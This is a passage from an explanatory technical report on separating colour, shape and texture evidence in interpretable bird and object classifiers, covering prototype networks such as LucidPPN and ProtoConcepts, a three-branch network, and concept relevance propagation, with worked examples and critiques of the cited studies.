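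This is a sensible way to choose the settings, but it hides much of the difference between networks in overall reliance on colour, which the dataset-wide suppression tests are meant to measure. If a network hardly reacts to hue, the calibration increases the hue shift until the activations move as much as they do under the other changes. A network that reacts strongly to hue gets a smaller shift, so the average reaction is the same in both cases. The scores can still be used to compare prototypes, since they show which ones lose unusually much similarity under the calibrated hue shift.

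The changes are also equally strong only on average. A hue shift alters a cardinal's head much more than a crow's, which it barely affects, and denoising alters a streaked sparrow more than a smooth gull. Since the calibration uses all the activations, part of the reaction may come from the background, although the researchers cropped the photographs to the bird. Matching the changes by another measure, such as the class separability that Jiang and colleagues used, could rank the factors differently.

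The modest strength creates another problem for hue. The setting that met the target was 0.1, a tenth of a turn around the colour circle, or about the distance from red to orange. A prototype that matches any warm colour would lose little similarity under this shift and get a low hue score, even if it wouldn't match a blue bird at all. The score therefore measures sensitivity to a small change in the property rather than how much of the similarity the property supplied, which is the quantity in the cardinal's table.

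### What the method found on birds

Nauta and colleagues tested the method on a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes, trained on CUB. The network classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, slightly below the 80.2% that Chen and colleagues had reported, a difference Nauta and colleagues could not explain. Every test photograph has 10,000 local scores, one for each combination of prototype and property, so the global scores are a more practical summary. Computing the global scores takes nearly 30,000 extra runs of the network, which is acceptable because it only has to be done once.

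Most global scores were positive, as expected if the changes usually remove something that the prototypes respond to. The scores for saturation and contrast were small and varied little. Those for shape, texture and especially hue varied widely, so these properties matter a lot to some prototypes and hardly at all to others. All five changes moved the network's activations by the same average amount. Saturation and contrast scored low because changing them mostly moved the activations in ways that had less effect on the distance from the prototypes, not because the network responded less to those changes.

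A person would probably misread some prototypes. One shows a pair of webbed feet and looks like a detector for the shape of the web, but its shape score is low and its hue score is high. Nauta and colleagues checked this by looking for photographs of other species that matched the prototype well, and found birds with red feet. Another prototype seems to show a red eye, but its hue score is fairly low, and a bird with a black eye also matched it well. The matching birds shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

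This check is the best evidence in the study because it uses unaltered photographs, so it doesn't depend on the image changes being clean. If the hue score were an artefact of the colour shift, we wouldn't particularly expect the best matches from other species to have red feet. However, the check covers only a few prototypes that the researchers selected, and they don't report how often such a check succeeds.

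The statistical evidence is less convincing. Nauta and colleagues computed the global scores separately from the training and test photographs, then compared the two sets with a Welch test, which checks whether two averages differ. They conclude that the scores are stable because the difference is not significant, but they report p-values below "3.5^-11". A p-value that small normally indicates that the averages do differ. The paper may contain a reporting error, or the p-values may belong to another test, such as one for correlation.

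Even a large p-value would not have shown that the scores are stable. The test compares the average over all 2,000 prototypes, which could stay the same while the individual scores changed. With so many prototypes, a difference too small to matter can also produce a very small p-value. A better test would measure how closely each prototype's training score agrees with its test score.

Nauta and colleagues also asked whether similar prototypes have similar explanations. Among the 9,000 pairs of prototypes from the same species, 63 were identical and 93 more were very close in the network's activations. Most of the close pairs had similar scores for the five properties, which suggests that some prototypes are redundant. This is only a weak test of the method, because two prototypes that are nearly the same list of numbers will usually have similar distances to any patch. Nauta and colleagues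 interpret the few close pairs with clearly different scores as prototypes that complement each other, but these pairs could also be a sign that the scores are sensitive to small differences.

### From one score to a factor map

Nauta and colleagues give one score per property for each match, at the position that matched best. The same subtraction works at all 49 positions of the grid, and the results would form a factor map for hue. The figures below illustrate the idea with four positions and invented distances.

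| Position | Distance before | Distance after hue shift | Loss of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Bill | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Breast | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Branch behind the bird | 2.00 | 1.95 | −0.01 |

A heatmap of these values would highlight the crest and fade towards the breast. A second map, for shape, would use the distances after the warp.

Such a map would overstate what the classifier used, because ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype. In this example, only the crest contributes to the species score, and the values for the bill and breast come from matches that the network computed but did not use. A more faithful map would take the local hue score of each of the species' ten prototypes at the position where it matches best, multiply it by the prototype's weight in the final sum, and leave the other positions empty, so at most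 ten of the 49 positions would have a value.

Neither map conserves relevance. In the worked example, hue and shape account for 1.66 of the 2.40 points of similarity, but the scores for all five properties need not add up to 2.40. Their total could be lower, because the changes are mild, or higher, because two changes can destroy the same evidence.

### Changes that affect more than one factor or part

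The scores assume that each change affects only one property. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't quite true, since denoising can also alter shape slightly, and they leave such interactions to future work.

The hue change has a similar side effect, because it also changes brightness. The usual formula for converting colour to greyscale, which Pach and colleagues also use, gives green much more weight than red or blue, because green looks brighter to people. Pure red has a brightness of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tenth of a turn towards orange raises this to 0.65, so the edge between a red head and a black mask becomes more than twice as strong. If a prototype responds to that edge, some of its hue score will be due to fine shape or contrast rather than hue. Correcting the brightness of each pixel after the shift could reduce this problem.

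A drop in similarity may also come from a property that is not on the list. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNets on CUB after applying heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint blocky marks, to the photographs of half the species. They then replaced compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly with the originals. In their examples, the similarity to the strongest prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. The network had evidently learned to use the compression marks, but the prototypes did not reveal this. The denoising filter would probably remove some of these marks too, and the method would then attribute their effect to the bird's texture.

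The changes also affect the whole photograph, while the score refers to one patch, and that patch's activations can depend on pixels far outside it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this by altering only pixels outside the displayed box to lower the similarity as much as possible. On CUB, the similarity of the strongest prototype fell by an average of 23.7% in a ProtoPNet built on a ResNet-34 and 7.0% in one built on VGG16, an older network in which each grid position takes in a smaller area of the image.

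These alterations were designed to do damage, and an ordinary hue shift would probably have less effect from outside the box. But it still changes every pixel, so part of a hue score for the head may come from the wing or the leaves behind the bird. A simple control would be to shift the hue only outside the patch and see how much of the score remains.

Sacha and colleagues largely removed the problem through training. They covered random parts of the training photographs and penalised the network if a prototype's similarity changed when they hid everything outside its patch. In the ResNet-34 version, the drop shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The model by Tomczyk and colleagues processes each part in isolation, so a hue shift could affect a match only through the part itself. Its prototypes include the red shoulder patch of the red-winged blackbird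 and the orange breast of the Baltimore oriole, which would be good subjects for a hue test.

### Showing more patches

Even an accurate factor score is vague. Ma and colleagues object that a high texture score does not specify "what kind of texture in particular", and Pach and colleagues make the same objection about colour. ProtoConcepts, the method by Ma and colleagues, shows examples instead of scores. It turns each prototype into a ball in activation space and displays the training patches whose activations fall inside it.

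For this to be honest, the network must treat all the patches in the ball as equally good examples. Ma and colleagues ensure this by capping the similarity. If *d* is now the squared distance to the centre of the ball and *r* is its learned radius, the similarity is the smaller of two values:

*g* = min( log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε)), log((*r* + 1) / (*r* + ε)) )

Near the centre, the second value is smaller and does not depend on the patch. Training pulls several prototypes of the correct species towards each photograph so that the balls contain patches. It also penalises large balls, which would mix unrelated features. Ma and colleagues then remove any prototype whose ball is empty. The change has little effect on accuracy. With a DenseNet-161, ProtoConcepts reached 80.7% on CUB, compared with 80.1% for the ordinary ProtoPNet.

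In one example, ProtoPNet explains its classification of a male ruby-throated hummingbird with a patch showing a red throat, so a user would probably conclude that red was the reason. ProtoConcepts shows several patches instead. The throat is red in some and grey in others, but they all show a grey head and a transition to a white breast, so red is probably not essential to the prototype.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the extra patches help people. Participants saw the explanations for a network's two most likely species and had to say which one it had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet; random guessing would give 50%. The improvement is modest, and participants didn't have to identify which property the network had used. A person still has to infer that from the patches, and if every patch in the ball is both red and smooth, more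 examples won't show whether the network used colour or texture.

Combining the two methods would require some care, because the cap on similarity hides small changes. Suppose the prototype in the worked example were a ball with a radius of 0.20, which caps the similarity at 1.79. The warp moved the patch from a distance of 0.10 to 0.15, both inside the ball, so the similarity would stay at 1.79 and the shape score would be zero. The hue score would fall from 1.30 to 0.69.

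### Letting users split a prototype

Showing many patches can also reveal that a prototype has no single meaning. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, give the example of a prototype whose patches show both throats and heads of different colours. A global hue score for such a prototype would average over two unlike groups and might not describe either.

YoursProtoP lets a user correct the network. It builds on PIP-Net, in which each channel is a prototype and the channels compete for each grid position. To save users from inspecting hundreds of prototypes, the program first searches for those whose patches form at least two separate clusters. The user looks at the ten patches that activate such a prototype most strongly and labels each one as concept A, concept B or something else. The program then copies the channel, freezes nearly all of the network,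 and trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B.

On CUB, Michalski and colleagues split ten prototypes using automatically chosen groups. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%, and average purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90. Purity depends only on body part, so a prototype that mixed red heads with brown heads would already have perfect purity. These figures show that the method can separate heads from wings, but not how well it separates colours.

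The user study is closer to that question, because participants chose the concepts themselves. It had 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets. Those who worked on birds judged 91.7% of the preselected prototypes to be mixed, and rated 88.3% of the new ones as more consistent than the originals. They took about six minutes. Results were weaker for cats and dogs, where users agreed on the labels only half the time, perhaps because many of the prototypes contained more than two concepts. YoursProtoP can make only two-way splits, although a user could repeat them.

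Unlike scoring, splitting also changes the network. The new prototypes describe the edited classifier, so even if a user can separate red patches from brown ones, this doesn't show that the original classifier distinguished them. The user's label doesn't control what the new channels learn, either. If all the red patches in group A are throats and all the brown ones in group B are heads, the copies may separate the parts and ignore the colour. Shifting the hue and measuring each copy's activation would quickly test this.

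## Separate network branches for colour and shape

Changing a photograph tests what a trained network responds to. The alternative is to split the photograph into its colours and everything else, and feed each to a separate part of the network, called a branch. The branch that doesn't receive colour can't use it, so there is no need to check whether a hue shift was strong enough to reveal a dependence on colour.

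### Three extractors for three factors

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, built a network with one branch each for shape, texture and colour. A segmentation program first cuts the main object out of the photograph. Three procedures, called extractors, then each produce a picture that should contain only one of these factors.

For shape, another network estimates how far each point of the object is from the camera, and the reduced picture records only these distances within the object's outline. A red bird and a brown bird in the same pose should give the same picture, unless the difference in colour changes the estimated distances.

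The texture extractor turns the object grey, cuts the rectangle around it into nine squares and keeps those that lie more than 99% inside the object. If fewer than four squares qualify, it starts again with 16, 25 or more smaller ones. It then joins four of the qualifying squares, chosen at random, into a new picture. This destroys the outline, but a square can still contain an eye or the edge of a wing feather, so the texture picture includes some fine shape.

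For colour, Ge and colleagues use phase scrambling. Any picture is a sum of waves with different spacings and directions, and phase scrambling shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength. This leaves a cloudy mixture of roughly the original colours. Some information about texture survives, because a scrambled zebra still has unusually strong waves at the spacing of its stripes. Ge and colleagues also tried a chart of 27 standard colours, with stripes as wide as each colour's share of the picture. The chart contains no shape or texture from the object, but it gave worse results, perhaps because the palette was coarse or because the leftover texture in the scrambled pictures had helped.

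Each reduced picture goes to its own ResNet-18, a small CNN that learns to classify from that picture alone. Ge and colleagues then freeze the three networks, join their outputs and train two further layers to make the final decision. To credit a factor, they multiply each of its activations *v* by the gradient of the class probability *p*, add up the products and replace a negative total with zero. For shape, this gives

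*S*(shape) = max(0, Σ *v*ᵢ · ∂*p*/∂*v*ᵢ)

They tested the system on three sets of ImageNet classes, each chosen because it seemed to depend mainly on one factor. The table shows the accuracy of each branch alone and of the full system, and the share of the credit that went to the expected factor.

| Classes chosen for | Shape branch | Texture branch | Colour branch | All three | Credit to expected factor |
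|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 84% | 71% | 95% | 47% |
| Texture | 64% | 81% | 65% | 90% | 62% |
| Colour | 70% | 73% | 82% | 92% | 69% |

In each set, the expected branch was the most accurate and got the most credit. The researchers also showed single reduced pictures to 109 people, who did best with the same factor as the networks in all three sets. However, people identified only 46.5% of the objects in the colour set from colour alone, compared with 82% for the network.

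The credit shares are less reliable for factors that rank below first. On the texture set, shape received only 5% of the credit, but accuracy fell from 90% to 83% when the system used only texture and colour. On the shape set, texture received almost twice as much credit as colour (35% against 18%), although removing texture lowered accuracy by 3 points and removing colour lowered it by 6. The shares also depend on the final layers. When Ge and colleagues replaced these layers with a simple average and one output layer, colour's share on the colour set rose from 69% to 95%.

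On the bird dataset CUB, colour received the most credit overall, which Ge and colleagues find reasonable because birds have similar shapes and all have feathers. The shares varied widely between species, with colour receiving 99% of the credit for the Kentucky warbler and texture receiving 73% for the American pipit, a streaky brown bird.

These figures describe whole pictures, and the design can't produce a factor map for texture or colour. The texture squares are no longer in their original places, and a scrambled picture keeps none of its spatial layout, so the credit can't be traced to a part such as a head or a wing.

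### The two branches of LucidPPN

LucidPPN, the network by Pach and colleagues, keeps the locations but separates only colour from everything else. Its greyscale branch receives the brightness of each pixel, which it computes from the red, green and blue values:

*w* = 0.299*r* + 0.587*g* + 0.114*b*

ConvNeXt-tiny, a modern CNN, turns this grey picture into a 28 by 28 grid. The colour branch starts from the colour photograph, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, so each pixel represents a block of about 8 by 8 original ones. Six small layers then process each pixel separately. The output at each position therefore depends only on the red, green and blue values of one pixel in the shrunken photograph.

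Each branch produces one map for each part of each species. With 12 parts and 200 species, each branch has 2,400 maps, such as one for the head of a cardinal and another for the head of a blue jay. The values lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well each position matches that part of that species.

For a given part and species, let *S*(*p*) be the greyscale value at position *p* and *C*(*p*) the colour value. LucidPPN multiplies the two maps, takes the maximum over all positions as the score of the part, and averages the scores of the *K* parts:

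*A*(*p*) = *S*(*p*) × *C*(*p*)

*a* = max over *p* of *A*(*p*)

species score = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₖ) / *K*

Unlike ProtoPNet, LucidPPN has no learned weights in the last step, so every part counts equally. Pach and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a version of the network with four parts and a photograph of a lazuli bunting, a small bird with a bright blue head.

| Part | Shape and texture | Colour | Part score |
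|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.86 |

This resembles the table for the cardinal at the start of the report, with the texture and shape columns merged. But the values are multiplied instead of added, so the colour value of 1.0 means only that colour did not lower the score, not that it contributed one point of evidence. If either value dropped to zero, the part score would be zero too, so in one sense each factor is responsible for the whole score.

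We can still divide the shortfall from a perfect match, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. For the fourth part, ln 0.8 is −0.22 and ln 0.9 is −0.11, so shape and texture account for about two thirds of the shortfall and colour for one third.

### When the branch scores do not multiply

Pach and colleagues also score each branch on its own by taking the maximum of that branch's map. The product of the two branch scores can differ from the combined score, because the two maps can peak at different locations. Suppose the network is detecting a cardinal's head and only two locations matter.

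| Location | Shape and texture | Colour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird's head in the wrong colour | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| A red berry | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The branch scores of 0.9 and 1.0 multiply to 0.90, which would be an excellent match, but the combined score is 0.40. The combined score can never exceed the product of the branch scores, because each branch's value at any location is at most that branch's maximum. A display that used the separate maxima could therefore overstate the evidence but not understate it.

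Reading both values at the location where their product is highest fixes this. Here the values are 0.4 for shape and 1.0 for colour, which correctly reflect the poor shape match and multiply to 0.40. Pach and colleagues say in their supplement that they take the colour from the place where the part is "most active". This solves the problem if they mean most active in the combined map. If they mean the greyscale map, the display would show 0.9 for shape and 0.3 for colour, and the product would be 0.27 instead of 0.40.

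### Where the parts come from

These equations don't make the first map of every species refer to the head. LucidPPN learns which part each map should refer to from another network, PDiscoNet, which van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) trained to find object parts using only photographs and species names.

PDiscoNet stores one list of activations for each part and one for the background. At every grid position, it measures the squared distance *d* between the local activations and each stored list, and converts the distances into shares that add up to one:

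share of part *k* = exp(−*d*ₖ) / (exp(−*d*₁) + exp(−*d*₂) + …)

If a position has squared distances of 0.5 to the head, 2.5 to the wing and 3.0 to the background, its shares are 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. A part's mask consists of its shares at every position in the image.

PDiscoNet must classify the bird from these parts, which encourages it to find informative ones. During training, van der Klis and colleagues randomly remove whole parts so that the model can't rely on the head alone. They also penalise parts that are spread out, parts that resemble each other, parts that change when the picture is rotated or moved, and parts that never appear in a batch of training pictures.

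The resulting masks match real body parts only roughly. Van der Klis and colleagues compared them with the labelled part positions in CUB, using a score that reaches 100 only if each discovered part corresponds exactly to one labelled part. PDiscoNet scored 38 with four parts and 57 with sixteen. A person also has to look at the masks and name each part, for example by deciding that part 1 is "the head".

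### The three losses

A loss is a penalty that training tries to reduce. All three of LucidPPN's losses use binary cross-entropy, which compares an output *v* between 0 and 1 with a target *t*:

−*t* log *v* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *v*)

| Loss | Output | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part loss | The greyscale maps of the correct species | PDiscoNet's part masks | 1.4 |
| Greyscale loss | The best greyscale value for every part and species | 1 for the correct species, 0 for the others | 1.0 |
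| Combined loss | The combined score for every part and species | 1 for the correct species, 0 for the others | 1.0 |

Without the part loss, accuracy dropped considerably and the prototypes of a species all converged on its most distinctive part. Increasing the weight of this loss made the maps overlap better with the masks, but eventually lowered accuracy.

The separation of colour from the other features comes from the inputs and would exist without the greyscale loss, although Pach and colleagues describe this loss as the one that disentangles them. The loss makes the greyscale branch learn to identify the species by itself, even when colour would have been enough, so the division of evidence between the branches partly reflects a choice about training. If both crest and colour identify a cardinal, for example, the greyscale loss pushes the network to make full use of the crest. Pach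 and colleagues kept the loss because accuracy fell without it.

The colour branch has no loss of its own and learns only through the product. Because no loss compares its maps with the part masks, its map for a red head can also be high on a red wing or a red berry. The branch could also give a high value to almost any colour, and a colour value of 1.0 would then mean very little. In the first version of their study, Pach and colleagues measured how selective the branch was by feeding it 125 evenly spaced colours and counting how many scored below 0.5. They found that starting the branch's training later made it less selective, although accuracy hardly changed.

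### What the separation costs

Pach and colleagues compare LucidPPN mainly with *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023). PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels, by learning to assign matching patches in two altered versions of the same picture to the same prototype. The score of a class is then a weighted sum of the prototypes present, with weights that are mostly zero and never negative. PIP-Net receives ordinary colour photographs and no part masks.

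A control network gives a more informative comparison. It has the same architecture as LucidPPN's greyscale branch and trains with the same part masks, but receives colour photographs. The table shows the percentage of test pictures each network classified correctly.

| Network | Birds (CUB) | Dogs | Flowers | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 77.4 | 92.1 | 86.1 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 80.8 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
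| LucidPPN | 81.5 | 79.4 | 95.0 | 91.6 |
| Greyscale branch alone | 80.1 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| Single colour branch, same part masks | 86.6 | 82.7 | 95.6 | 91.9 |

LucidPPN has the best results of the published prototype networks on cars and flowers, but the single colour branch is more accurate on all four datasets. Separating colour and shape lowers accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on birds, 3.3 on dogs, and less than one on cars and flowers. PDiscoNet, which supplies LucidPPN's parts, also classifies birds more accurately than LucidPPN, reaching about 86% to 87% on CUB.

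Colour improved accuracy on the bird dataset CUB by 6.5 points when it was given to a single network, but by only 1.4 points when it was added as a separate branch. The likely reason is that birds differ in patterns of colour, which neither branch can recognise. The greyscale branch can find a stripe above the eye but can't tell that it is yellow. The colour branch can't find the stripe because it never compares neighbouring pixels, and a stripe much narrower than 8 pixels blends into its surroundings before the branch receives it. Neither branch can detect the border between a red area and an equally bright green one, since that border is missing from the greyscale image too.

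Colour did not help LucidPPN classify cars, and the single colour branch was only 0.2 points better than the greyscale one. Pach and colleagues point out that manufacturers sell the same car model in many colours.

The ranking of colour depends heavily on how much of the image the other extractors preserve. Ge and colleagues found that colour matters most on CUB, which seems to conflict with the strong greyscale result on birds, but the two studies compared colour with very different inputs. A greyscale photograph keeps everything except hue and saturation, while a distance map and four random squares leave out most of a bird's markings.

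### Changing the hue

Pach and colleagues also tested how the networks respond to wrong colours. They rotated the hues of the CUB test pictures by random amounts and then scaled the red, green and blue values of each pixel to restore its original brightness. This correction avoids changing the edges between light and dark areas, which the simple hue shift in the previous section did.

| Network | Original hues | Random hues |
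|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| Greyscale branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The greyscale result follows from the design. If the brightness of every pixel stays the same, the branch receives the same input and produces the same output, so this row only confirms that the software works as intended.

With correct hues, LucidPPN's colour branch raised accuracy by 1.6 points over greyscale alone, but with random hues it lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Colour can evidently influence many decisions in which it isn't needed, since a low colour value can cancel a good match in shape. Comparing accuracy with and without the colour branch would not reveal this influence.

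PIP-Net's much larger fall suggests that it depends more on colour, but the two networks also differ in part supervision and scoring. The single colour branch would have been a better comparison, but Pach and colleagues tested it on only two classes. They recoloured photographs of red cardinals in yellow and indigo. Only LucidPPN recognised the cardinal in 34 cases, and only the single branch did in one. The single branch mistook one yellow cardinal for a blue-winged warbler and an indigo one for an indigo bunting. With recoloured photographs of a Lamborghini model that is usually red, the corresponding counts were 24 and 3. These examples show the intended behaviour, but we can't estimate the general size of the difference from two classes with such typical colours.

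### Whether people understand the explanations

LucidPPN explains each part with five grey patches, a bar of colours and five colour patches from training photographs. It can also print the values of the two branches and their product next to them. Pach and colleagues tested whether this helps in two online studies.

In the first study, 90 workers each answered ten questions, with 30 workers for each of three networks. As in the ProtoConcepts study, they had to say which of two likely species the network had chosen, but this time they saw the prototypes without any numbers.

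| Explanation from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 60.0% |
| LucidPPN | 67.9% |
| Single colour branch, same part masks | 69.9% |

LucidPPN did better than PIP-Net, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.044). The single colour branch, a control that does not separate colour from other features, did at least as well. Pach and colleagues therefore conclude that most of the improvement comes from the part supervision, which lets people compare one species' head with another's. In the first version of the study, which had only 60 workers and no single-branch control, they presented the same improvement as evidence that LucidPPN's explanations were less ambiguous.

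In the second study, 40 workers each answered ten questions and rated the influence of colour on a scale from 1 to 5. Pach and colleagues counted colour as important if LucidPPN classified the picture correctly but its greyscale branch did not, and as unimportant if both were correct. Workers who saw the patches and colour bars without numbers judged colour's importance correctly 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who also saw the numerical scores were correct 60.9% of the time.

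Showing grey patches and colours separately did not help people judge the importance of colour. They needed the numbers, and even then they were wrong in about four cases out of ten. The task may have been harder than necessary, because each question showed only one randomly chosen part, while the correct answer depended on the whole decision. The definition of importance is also rather narrow, since the hue test shows that colour can strongly influence how a picture is classified even when the greyscale branch would have classified it correctly.

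The patches can also mislead. Pach and colleagues found that only 61% of the patches shown for prototypes on CUB had a combined score above 0.9, so many were not especially good matches. Adding another loss raised this share to 95% and slightly lowered accuracy. With a mild version of that loss, they could remove all prototypes that lacked a strong example and keep accuracy at 81.6%.

### What the inputs guarantee

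Because the branches are separate, the greyscale branch can't distinguish two photographs that differ only in hue or saturation, and the colour branch can use only the average colour of a small block, not how pixels are arranged. PDiscoNet trains on colour photographs, but LucidPPN uses PDiscoNet's masks only during training, so they can't carry colour information into the greyscale branch when it classifies a new picture.

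The colour branch is also unusually easy to inspect. Since its output depends on only three numbers, a researcher could compute that output for every possible colour of a given part, such as a cardinal's head. The results would show exactly which colours matter, answering the objection that a factor score shows only that colour matters. The colour bar that LucidPPN displays is less direct because it samples colours from the best-matching patches, and these colours may come from leaves behind the bird or be shades that the branch doesn't respond to.

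Brightness, however, reaches both branches. Black, white and grey differ only in brightness, so the black of a crow can raise both the greyscale value and the colour value, and the explanation will then show it under both headings. Pach and colleagues tested a version whose colour branch received only the hue. Its accuracy was 81.1% on birds and 94.1% on flowers, compared with 81.5% and 95.0% for the full version. Most of the accuracy therefore does not depend on the overlap.

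A hue-only branch, however, can't distinguish some colours. Black, white and grey have no hue, and software normally stores their hue as 0, the same as pure red. The colour branch then couldn't distinguish a crow from a cardinal, and only the greyscale branch could. Without saturation, the colour branch also couldn't distinguish a vivid red from a faint pink. For birds, it might be better to give the colour branch hue and saturation but not brightness.

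Only the colour branch reliably shows where in the photograph its evidence comes from, because each colour value depends on one small block. A greyscale value at the bird's head can include information from the rest of the bird, as in other deep networks.

The greyscale branch also doesn't separate shape from texture. In the white pelican example, LucidPPN could show whether a prototype depends on the orange of the beak, but it couldn't separate the shape of the beak from the texture of the neck feathers. Pach and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest processing shape and texture separately in future work.

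### Later criticism and related designs

The most specific criticism of LucidPPN is that it needs another network to discover its parts. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, compare nine prototype networks and find that only LucidPPN has this requirement. LucidPPN also needs additional losses and more than one stage of training. Their own network, OPAL, gives each class a fixed set of channels and makes all channels compete at every position. This is enough to keep the prototypes apart, so OPAL trains in one stage with a single standard loss. But OPAL receives ordinary colour photographs and doesn't separate colour from shape, so it replaces only LucidPPN's method of finding parts.

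LucidPPN's dependence on PDiscoNet is inconvenient, and errors in PDiscoNet's masks become errors in LucidPPN's parts. This is probably not a fundamental weakness, since Pach and colleagues note that any method of finding parts could supply the masks. On CUB, human labels could replace at least some of them.

Separation by input works best where the data already come in separate layers. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a network for geographical data in which every input channel has its own prototypes. The network compares each channel with its prototypes separately and keeps the best match for each, so a similarity score always belongs to a known channel. Colour is almost as easy to separate, because a simple formula removes it from a photograph, but no such formula exists for texture.

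*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) instead penalises a prototype network for relying on texture. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the final model classified by texture 30% of the time, compared with 55% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and its accuracy in identifying the shape rose from 19% to 30%. When a familiar texture covered an unfamiliar shape, the texture still misled the model in 40% of cases, down from 70%. The penalty reduces the network's reliance on texture, but it doesn't show how much texture and shape each contributed to a particular decision.

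A third branch for texture would need an input that contains texture but no shape. The joined squares by Ge and colleagues come closest, but they lose location and keep some fine shape. Another option is to restrict the branch to small greyscale patches, much as LucidPPN restricts its colour branch to single pixels. This branch could not recognise a bird's outline, and its output would still have a location. But the patch size would determine what counts as texture, and any patch large enough to show the barring on a feather could also show the curve of a small bill.

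## Relevance maps for single channels

Separate branches require a new network, and in LucidPPN they lowered accuracy. An ordinary network already separates its evidence to some extent, because some of its channels respond mainly to colours and others mainly to lines or patterns. An ordinary relevance map adds up the values of all the channels, but concept relevance propagation (CRP) keeps them separate. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) present CRP in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method by Bach and colleagues.

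### How LRP passes relevance back

A unit *j* multiplies each input activation *a*ᵢ by a learned weight *w*ᵢⱼ and adds up the products:

*z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ

*z*ⱼ = *z*₁ⱼ + *z*₂ⱼ + …

If the unit has relevance *R*ⱼ, LRP gives input *i* a share in proportion to its product:

*R*(*i* ← *j*) = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

For example, if two inputs contribute 0.35 and 0.15 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.7 and 0.3. An input usually feeds several units, and its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The shares that each unit passes back add up to its relevance *R*ⱼ, so LRP conserves relevance.

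The division produces very large relevance values when positive and negative products nearly cancel. With products of +5.0 and −4.9, *z*ⱼ is only 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into +50 and −49. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use modified rules for most of their maps. In the last layers, they add a small constant to the denominator. In most of the convolutional layers, they pass relevance only to inputs with positive products, which keeps the map stable but hides any input that lowered a unit's value. In the first layer, they divide the relevance equally among all inputs. The red, green and blue values of a pixel therefore always receive the same relevance, so only the choice of channel can show that colour mattered.

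### Blocking every channel but one

CRP runs the network as usual and starts the backward pass from the score of one class. When it reaches the chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, and then continues down to the pixels. The rule gains one factor:

*R*(*i* ← *j* | *c*) = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × δ × *R*ⱼ

Here δ is 1 if unit *j* belongs to the chosen channel *c*, and 0 otherwise.

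Suppose the score for "cardinal" depends on just two channels, each with a weight of 2. The "red" channel has an activation of 1.5 and contributes 3, and the "curved edge" channel has an activation of 0.5 and contributes 1, which gives a score of 4. The crest, cheek and bill supplied 0.90, 0.45 and 0.15 of the red activation. The crest and bill supplied 0.15 and 0.35 of the curved-edge activation. CRP then gives these values:

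| Region | Red channel | Curved-edge channel | Ordinary map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Cheek | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Bill | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The channel maps always add up to the ordinary map, because the backward pass only multiplies relevance by fixed shares and adds the results. If the red channel responded only to colour and no other channel responded to colour, its map would be the factor map for colour.

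A user can also select several channels. Selecting two from the same layer gives the sum of their maps, while selecting one from each of two layers gives only the relevance that passed through both. In principle, the second kind of selection could isolate an attribute such as "red head" by following relevance from a late channel for heads to an early channel for red. Achtibat and colleagues use such paths to find which lower channels a channel's relevance comes from. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel they call "animal on branch" received its relevance partly from lower channels for horizontal wood and partly from lower channels for colourful feathers.

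Every layer has the same total relevance, so channels from different layers can't simply be combined in one table. Adding the relevance of the late head channel to that of the early red channel would count some of the evidence twice.

### Finding out what a channel means

CRP identifies a channel only by its number. To find out what a channel represents, researchers usually collect the photographs that activate it most and look for common features. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the photographs in which the channel has the most relevance, a method they call relevance maximisation. The two collections can differ a lot because later layers may give little weight to a strong activation or cancel it.

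They found two channels in the first layer of a bird classifier that both seem to detect green if one looks only at their strongest activations. But the photographs with the highest relevance for one of them show that the network uses it to detect yellow. The learned weights show that red light strongly suppresses the other channel but hardly affects this one, so it can also respond to yellow, which is a mixture of red and green light.

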